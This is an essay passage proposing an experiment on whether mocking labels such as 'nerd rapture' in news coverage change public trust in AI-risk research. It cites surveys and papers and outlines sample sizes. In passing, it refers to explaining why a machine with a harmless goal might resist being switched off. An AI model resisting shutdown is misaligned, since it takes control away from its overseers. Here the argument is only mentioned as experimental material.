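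The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in the same researchers' 2022 report. If news coverage were quickly changing people's minds, opinion should have moved after ChatGPT's release, when the number of articles about AI multiplied. The similarity is only weak evidence against a large effect, because hopeful and frightening stories may have cancelled each other out.

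### How to test the word "rapture"

None of these experiments compared readers who saw a religious label with readers who didn't, so they can't settle the complaint that "nerd rapture" prejudices people against the argument. Events in 2023 offer a hint, since ridicule did not keep the subject out of politics. That year the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said the claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". As *Big bang, low bar* notes, people were discussing the same claims that year in the White House and Downing Street, and in November the British government held a summit on AI safety.

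Mocking coverage may have kept the singularity out of academic research for longer, if Bostrom was right that serious researchers stayed away for fear of looking like crackpots. But those researchers feared the opinion of other scholars. Newspaper readers have no academic reputation to protect, so the coverage may not have affected them in the same way.

A direct test of whether such coverage changes readers' beliefs would be fairly cheap. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable method. Participants answered questions about AI and did a short writing task, both before and after reading a randomly chosen packet of the kind of material people find online. In a test of the rapture label, the writing task would show whether readers started to use religious language themselves.

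Researchers could give every participant a short article about the Singularity Institute with one of three openings. The first would call the Singularity "a sort of nerd rapture", as *Businessweek* did, the second would call it a science-fiction daydream, and the third would simply define it. Half the readers of each version would also get two sentences explaining why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off.

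Participants would then say how much they trusted the institute's researchers and whether the argument deserved serious study, and explain in their own words why a machine might harm people. They would answer the same questions again a month later. The article would end with a link to a longer account of the argument, and recording who opened it would also test Goode's claim, because a joke that lowers trust might still make people curious.

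Researchers would need about 550 people per opening at the follow-up to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found. If half of the participants dropped out, they would have to start with about 3,300. They should also ask participants about religion beforehand, because someone who believes in the Rapture may not take the word as an insult, and Bingaman and colleagues cite surveys in which religious Americans viewed AI less favourably than others did.

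If calling the singularity a daydream did as much damage as calling it a rapture, the problem would be mockery in general rather than the religious comparison in particular. If the damage appeared only among people who hadn't read the explanation, reporters could keep the joke and add two sentences of explanation.
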